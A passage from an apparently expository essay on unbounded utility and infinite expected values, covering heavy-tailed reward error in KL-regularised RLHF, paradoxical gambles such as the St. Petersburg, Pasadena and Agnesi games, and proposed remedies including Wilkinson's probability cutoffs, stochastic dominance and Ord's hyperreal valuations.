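| 0.50 | 11 | 9.9 |
| 0.006 | 20 | 8.0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5.05 |

Mild selection nearly doubles the true utility. Stronger selection loses almost all of this gain, because a measured utility of 1,000 nearly always comes from a huge error, whether the true utility is 0 or 10. Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally for errors with sufficiently heavy tails.

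If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the result is much better. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so under the preference distribution the true utility is distributed exactly as it would be without the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided the true utility has no upper limit. This conclusion relies on an unstated assumption that the partition function stays finite. An error whose tail falls like exp(−x) is light-tailed, but it makes the partition function infinite once β reaches 1, so no optimum exists.

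Independence may be the less realistic assumption. In their counterexample, the true utility follows a standard bell curve, and errors occur only when the true utility is between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2. As selection becomes stricter, it favours actions with a modest true utility and a large error, so the average true utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher true utilities within the range need smaller errors to be selected, so the average moves to the top of the range.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found that too much training on a learned reward reduces true quality, even though the rewards they measured seem light-tailed.

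Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that does not require independence. The average error after training is at most

√(1 + chi-squared divergence) × typical error before training

where the divergence is from the distribution of the reward model's training data, and the typical error is the square root of the average squared error on that data. If this error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a chi-squared divergence of 3 can double it to 0.2. A divergence of 99 raises the bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. A small KL divergence does not prevent this, since it can coexist with an enormous chi-squared divergence.

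Another option is to clip rewards to a fixed range, which is the training version of bounded utility. Researchers commonly clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. But clipping removes the heavy tail whether it came from the errors or from the true utility. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish large gains and losses from even larger ones, although the difference matters a great deal in finance.

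*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. The paper favours improving the reward itself. Some recent large-scale training omits the penalty.

One such correction lowers the reward of responses whose quality is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces an uncertain reward r with

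−ln(expectation of exp(−β × r))/β

where the expectation is over the possible values of r for a single response. If these follow a bell curve, the corrected reward is the mean minus β/2 times the variance. With β = 1, a response with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 gets a corrected reward of 2, while one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 7.5. The correction has its own exponential moment, this time for low rewards. If very low values of r are not exponentially rare, the expectation is infinite and the corrected reward is minus infinity, however high the mean is.

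## Comparing gambles that have no finite expected value

Bounding utility changes what a chooser wants, and tempering limits how strongly the chooser pursues it. The remaining remedies keep utility unbounded and change how the theory ranks gambles. Some exclude gambles whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined. Others compare those gambles by a different rule or assign them infinite values.

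### Admitting only well-behaved gambles

Unbounded utilities are harmless if very high ones are improbable enough, as they were under the combined leverage and complexity penalties. One could therefore reply to Christiano's impossibility proofs by keeping unbounded utility but allowing only gambles whose expected absolute utility is finite, much as Fishburn's 1975 axioms do.

Such a collection allows most ordinary reasoning. An even chance of two gambles with expected utilities of 3 and 5 has an expected utility of 4, so finite mixtures stay inside the collection. A gamble also stays inside when we learn something, because learning that an event of probability 1/10 has happened multiplies the gamble's expected absolute utility by at most ten. But infinite mixtures can leave the collection. For example, a sure outcome of utility 2^n is inside for every positive integer n, but choosing among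 these outcomes with probabilities 2^-n gives a St. Petersburg gamble, which is outside.

The restriction excludes the gamble in Christiano's first proof, because each term of its expected utility is 1.5 times the previous one. The Countable Sure Thing Principle also holds inside the collection, for the same reason it holds with bounded utility.

The restriction is useful only if the gambles that people face belong to the collection. De Blanc's theorem shows that they do not if a person has an unbounded computable utility function and a prior that takes every computable hypothesis seriously. Goodsell doubts that decision theory could settle whether the gambles people face belong to the collection. Asking whether the expected number of happy lives is finite is like asking whether the expected mass of gold in the universe is finite, and nobody would study decision theory to answer that.

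Martin Smith and Frank Hong defend the restriction by arguing that if we know a coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, and whatever we know has probability one, then the large prizes in the St. Petersburg game have probability zero. Goodsell replies with a dartboard divided into infinitely many regions, each of which the dart has a positive probability of hitting. Suppose hitting a region of probability p yields 1/p units of utility. Every region then adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Smith and Hong would have to show that nobody could face this gamble.

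### The value of the far future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that every real choice falls outside the restricted collection if we judge outcomes by total welfare and count future lives equally. The argument begins with games like the Pasadena game, whose expected utility depends on the order in which its terms are added.

The Agnesi game is a smooth version. Its payoff v can be any real number and follows the Cauchy distribution, with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)). The density is symmetric about zero, but large payoffs are fairly common. The chance of winning more than 10 is about 3 percent, and more than 100 about 0.3 percent. Payoffs between 10 and 100 add about 0.73 to the expected utility, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount. The gains therefore contribute infinity and the losses minus infinity, so the expected utility is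 undefined, not zero.

Even a tiny chance of playing such a game has the same effect. Suppose an act leads to the Agnesi game with probability one in a million and otherwise yields 5 units. Its expected utility is also undefined, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity.

It might therefore be enough that somebody could play the Pasadena game one day. Wilkinson does not rely on this, because we may know that nobody will. Giving every outcome a positive probability also doesn't require giving a positive probability to every probability distribution over outcomes.

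The main argument uses a model of the distant future, when life may occupy many separate clusters, such as groups of galaxies. The accelerating expansion of the universe would eventually carry the clusters so far apart that nothing in one could affect another, and no local disaster could destroy them all. Each year, a cluster has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out. The total value is the number of cluster-years multiplied by the average value of a cluster-year, which could be positive or negative.

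If the two chances are equal, the clusters are certain to die out eventually. But the probability that they last for more than v cluster-years in total falls only as fast as 1/√v, so exceeding a total 100 times as large is only 10 times less likely. The expected number of cluster-years is therefore infinite. If the average cluster-year is as likely to be bad as good, the expected value is undefined. Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with the Aquila game, which is simpler and has the same relevant properties. A skewed version of the game makes good futures more probable than bad ones.

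Exactly equal chances would be a remarkable coincidence. If founding is more likely than dying out, the clusters may last forever, making the outcome infinite. Wilkinson sets such outcomes aside. If dying out is more likely, the expected total is finite.

Uncertainty about the rates makes the argument less fragile, as a simpler example from Ord shows. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 percent. Risks between 0.1 and 1 percent contribute about 230 years to our expected survival time, and each successive range ten times smaller contributes another 230, so the total is infinite. The same happens in the cluster model if we are unsure how far the death rate exceeds the founding rate and the gap could be arbitrarily small.

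One could object that some physical disaster might strike every cluster at once. Wilkinson replies that we should give some probability to such disasters being impossible. Any positive probability is enough to make the expected value of every act undefined, so expected value cannot even rank two breakfast cereals equally when they have the same effects.

This conclusion depends on utility being proportional to total value. If utility is the cube root of value, with losses treated symmetrically, the expected utility in the cluster model is finite. But Wilkinson doubts that anything other than the need for a finite sum would justify this attitude to risk. Cube-root utility is also unbounded, so a St. Petersburg gamble with cubed prizes still has infinite expected utility.

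### Finite differences between infinite gambles

Two gambles without finite expected utilities can still differ by a finite amount. In 2008, Mark Colyvan proposed subtracting one gamble's utility from the other's in each state of the world, then averaging the differences, weighted by probability, to get the relative expectation. Suppose the same coin tosses determine the prizes for two St. Petersburg tickets, but one ticket always pays an extra unit. The difference is 1 however the coin lands, so the relative expectation is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The same method shows that a Pasadena game with an extra unit is better than the original.

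This fails if the two Pasadena games use different coins, because the positive and negative differences then both add up to infinity. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* instead orders each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and compares those at the same position, such as the two medians. The difference is again 1 at every position.

Neither version can compare the Pasadena game with a guaranteed 0.5 units. The differences are the game's payoffs minus 0.5, and their average is no better defined than the average of the payoffs themselves. The comparison requires a way to value the game on its own.

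Kenny Easwaran uses repeated play to define a gamble's *weak expectation* in *Strong and weak expectations* (2008). If someone plays the Pasadena game enough times, the probability that their average payoff is close to ln 2, about 0.693, becomes as high as we like. The game is therefore better than a guaranteed 0.5 units. The convergence is weak because the running average never settles permanently in a single endless series of plays. Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

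Repetition does not help with the Agnesi game. The average of a million independent plays has exactly the same distribution as one play.

Easwaran later proposed the *principal value*, which is calculated by ignoring payoffs larger than some cutoff in either direction and then raising the cutoff. For the Pasadena game, counting payoffs of size 2 or less gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Cutoffs of 3, 4 and 7 give 0.83, 0.58 and 0.78, and the results converge to 0.693 as the cutoff rises. The principal value of the Agnesi game is 0, because its gains and losses cancel at every cutoff.

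However, the cutoffs depend on where zero is. Suppose a game pays 2^n or −2^n, each with probability 1/2^(n+1). Its principal value is 0. If we add one unit to every payoff, a cutoff of 1,024 includes the loss of 1,023 but not the gain of 1,025, and the total is about 0.5. A cutoff of 1,025 includes both, and the total is about 1. The total keeps alternating between these values as the cutoff rises. Since the zero of utility is arbitrary, Easwaran accepts only principal values that are stable under such shifts.

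Wilkinson avoids this by cutting off probability instead of payoffs. We order the outcomes from worst to best, remove the same small probability from each end, average the rest, and let the removed probability shrink to zero. The game with the added unit is then worth exactly 1. We can compare still more gambles by matching two of them as Meacham does and applying this procedure to their differences.

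The table gives the verdict on the first option in each pair. The last row is for the skewed Aquila game, in which good futures are more likely than bad ones.

| Comparison | Relative expectation, matched by position | Weak expectation | Principal value | Wilkinson's rule for differences | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg with an extra unit, or without | better | none | none | better | better |
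| Pasadena, or a certain 0.5 | none | better | better | better | none |
| Agnesi, or nothing | none | none | equal | equal | none |
| 60% chance of the skewed Aquila game, or 50% | none | none | none | better | none |

### What the extra comparisons cost

Under Wilkinson's rule, the advantage in the last row is infinite, so any increase in the chance of a future skewed towards good outcomes, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value has this consequence. This consequence resembles Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't require a mugger or a tiny chance.

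The rule also violates Independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change their order. Let G pay 4^n or −4^n, each with probability 1/2^(n+1), and let S pay 4^n with probability 1/2^n. By symmetry G is worth 0, so one unit for certain is better than G.

Suppose we flip a coin and replace either option with S if it lands heads. In the mixture of G and S, a gain of 4^n is three times as probable as a loss of 4^n. In the mixture of S and the certain unit, the same gain is twice as probable as the loss in the first mixture. When we remove a fixed probability from each end, making gains more probable also means that larger gains remain. Gains that are three times as probable therefore contribute roughly nine times as much, and gains that are twice as probable contribute roughly four times as much. Since 9 − 1 is more than 4, the mixture with G ranks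 higher, although G alone ranks lower than the certain unit. If we simply subtracted the probabilities, the tails would be equal, since 3 − 1 = 2, and the certain unit would decide the ranking.

Wilkinson points to impossibility results showing that any theory that satisfies Independence must violate one of several other plausible conditions. Another reason to cut equally from both ends is that no other way of approaching the ends always values a symmetric gamble at its centre.

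Goodsell describes an ordering that satisfies both Independence and stochastic dominance. It replaces every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t. One gamble is at least as good as another if its expected utility after this replacement is at least as high for every large enough t. This ordering ranks the certain unit above G, both before and after each is mixed with S.

Ranking gambles by their capped expectations gives odd results in other cases. A gamble that yields utility n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2. Its expectation is 1.998 with a cap of 10 and below 2 with any other cap, so the ordering ranks it below a guaranteed 2. The symmetric game with payoffs of 2^n and −2^n ranks equal to receiving nothing, but if one unit is added to every payoff, it ranks below a guaranteed unit.

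Goodsell uses this ordering to show that unbounded utility, Independence and stochastic dominance are jointly consistent. The ordering also shows that, without a further assumption, even a finite expected utility does not determine what an infinite gamble is worth. The most natural argument for that assumption relies on the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Goodsell rejects. People who exclude gambles without finite expected utilities can still use this argument.

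### Dominance against an uncertain background

Stochastic dominance settles only one comparison in the table. Tarsney proposes that uncertainty about the rest of the world lets dominance settle many more.

Suppose someone can accept a coin flip that gains 3 units on heads and loses 1 on tails. On its own, accepting does not dominate declining, because it might lead to a loss. Now suppose an independent background adds an amount with a Cauchy distribution, scaled so that half the probability lies between −100 and 100. For any level x, accepting raises the total from below x to at least x if the coin lands heads and the background is up to 3 units below x. It lowers the total from at least x to below x if the coin lands tails and the background is less than 1 unit above x. The background density changes by at most about 4 percent over 4 units, so the first case is nearly three times as probable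 as the second. Accepting therefore makes the total more likely to reach every level, so it dominates declining.

If the background were a bell curve, stochastic dominance would fail at extremely low levels of utility, where the density changes too steeply. The heavy tails that make expected utility undefined here help it hold.

Stochastic dominance does not require Pascal to pay the mugger. If paying costs 1 unit, it lowers the chance that the total is above zero by about 0.3 percentage points. A prize with probability 10^-30 can raise that chance by at most 10^-30, so paying does not dominate refusing. If the prize is large enough, paying makes some very high totals more likely, so refusing does not dominate paying either, and the two acts are unranked.

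### Infinite numbers as expected values

Ord keeps the idea that every gamble has a value but allows infinite values of different sizes. These values are hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. We can think of a hyperreal number as an infinite sequence of real numbers. The number 5 is the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, the infinite number ω is 1, 2, 3, …, and 2ω is 2, 4, 6, ….

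Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. A set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, but for other sets, such as the odd positions, we have to decide whether they count as large. An *ultrafilter* is a complete and consistent list of these decisions. Proving that an ultrafilter exists requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one fully.

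Ord replaces an infinite sum with the sequence of its running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω. To value a gamble, we go through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, adding each level multiplied by its probability. In the St. Petersburg gamble, levels 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute 1, and all other levels contribute 0. The running totals are

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

The nth entry is log2 n rounded down, so the gamble is worth log2 ω rounded down, written ⌊log2(ω)⌋.

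If we group the sum by coin flip rather than by utility level, every flip contributes 1 and the total is ω. The two groupings have the same positive terms and differ only in the zeros between them, but after a million terms the sum is 19 when grouped by utility level and 1,000,000 when grouped by flip. Ord acknowledges that different groupings give incompatible answers and chooses to group by utility level.

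With that choice, a one-half chance of the ticket is worth half as much as the ticket. Any positive real chance of an outcome worth ω is far better than the ticket, because log2 ω is smaller than every fixed fraction of ω.

Multiplying every prize by a constant can fail to multiply the gamble's value by the same constant. Doubling every prize gives a value of 2⌊log2(ω)⌋ − 2, slightly less than double the original. Tripling every prize gives 3⌊log2(ω)⌋ minus either 3 or 6, depending on the ultrafilter.

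Adding a unit to every prize can even lower the value. At position 1,024, the running total is 10 for the original ticket but 9.998 for the improved one, because its prize of 1,025 has not yet entered the sum. The improved ticket's total is lower at every power of two, so if the powers of two form a large set under the ultrafilter, the improved ticket is worth infinitesimally less. Ord treats claims that hold only for some ultrafilters as indeterminate, so whether the extra unit makes the ticket better would be indeterminate.

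As a possible repair, Ord suggests adding up the outcomes in order of increasing utility and stopping when a probability of 1/ω remains. Doubling the prizes then doubles the value, and the extra unit always helps. But a one-half chance of the ticket is worth half a unit less than half the ticket, because removing 1/ω of the probability from the mixture removes 2/ω of the ticket's own probability. Wilkinson ran into the same kind of problem when cutting by probability.

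### Streams, and an outcome worth as much as the ticket

The same method gives values to infinite streams of welfare. A stream of 1, 1, 1, … is worth ω, and a stream of 2, 2, 2, … is worth 2ω. These values satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity.

The ultrafilter again decides some cases. The running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is one unit ahead of that of 0, 1, 0, 1, … at odd positions and level with it at even ones. The first stream is better if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and equal otherwise. If we accept only the comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, the ranking is the same as under the older overtaking criterion, by which a stream is better if its running total eventually stays ahead. The hyperreal numbers then assign values to streams but don't rank any more pairs. Choosing one ultrafilter would rank every pair, but nobody could write the ranking down, as the theorems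 of Zame and Lauwers lead us to expect.

The values also depend on position. Putting a zero in front of the sequence 1, 2, 3, … lowers its value by ω, because this is the same as subtracting one unit at each time. For people spread through space, the method needs a central point from which to start adding.

A stream with one unit of welfare at times 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing at other times, has running totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. These are the same as the St. Petersburg ticket's, so the stream and the ticket have the same hyperreal value. But the stream is certain to provide infinite welfare, while the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount, so anyone who swapped the stream for the ticket would be worse off however the coin landed.

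This is an instance of Russell and Isaacs's argument that nothing can be a fair price for the ticket, which explicitly covers hyperreal utilities.

Ord considers denying that a guaranteed outcome could have a value like ⌊log2(ω)⌋. The ticket could then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one. But sparse streams have such values, so we would have to stop treating gambles and infinite futures uniformly. Ord's best guess is that we should instead abandon the principle that a gamble cannot be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes, though Lin would then still lose her $50.

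Ord lists several other limitations. The choice of ω as the place to stop adding is arbitrary, since ω/2 also lies beyond every finite number. When the parts are themselves infinite, two streams can have the same value even though one is better at every time. A stream with ω units at every time should be worth ω × ω, but so is the stream 1, 3, 5, …, which has only finitely many units at each time. Finally, any positive real chance of an infinitely valuable outcome still outweighs every finite good.

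### Whether the weights can now add up to one

The rules for comparing gambles do not supply a missing preference distribution. Excluding some gambles does not change the partition function, because it sums weights over outcomes. Relative expectations, like Wentworth's subtraction of an infinite constant, give differences in utility but not probabilities. Principal values and Wilkinson's rule work when large gains and losses cancel, but exponential weights are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Stochastic dominance requires probabilities to begin with.

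Hyperreal numbers come closer to allowing a uniform distribution over an infinite range. Ord suggests that a uniform distribution over all positive numbers might have density 1/ω, where ω is an infinite hyperreal number. Similarly, if we count whole numbers from 1 up to ω and give each a probability of 1/ω, the probabilities add up to exactly one.

The same step works for Wentworth's paperclips, where the code for x paperclips took about N − x bits on a list of N outcomes. Replacing N with ω gives a total weight of 2^ω − 1 and code lengths of about ω − 3 bits for three paperclips and ω − 5 bits for five. The constant that Wentworth subtracted now has a definite value, and the two code lengths still differ by 2 bits.

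But each finite number of paperclips now has an infinitesimal probability, and so does any finite range. About half the probability falls on ω − 1 paperclips and a quarter on ω − 2, which are infinite numbers that were not on the original list of outcomes.
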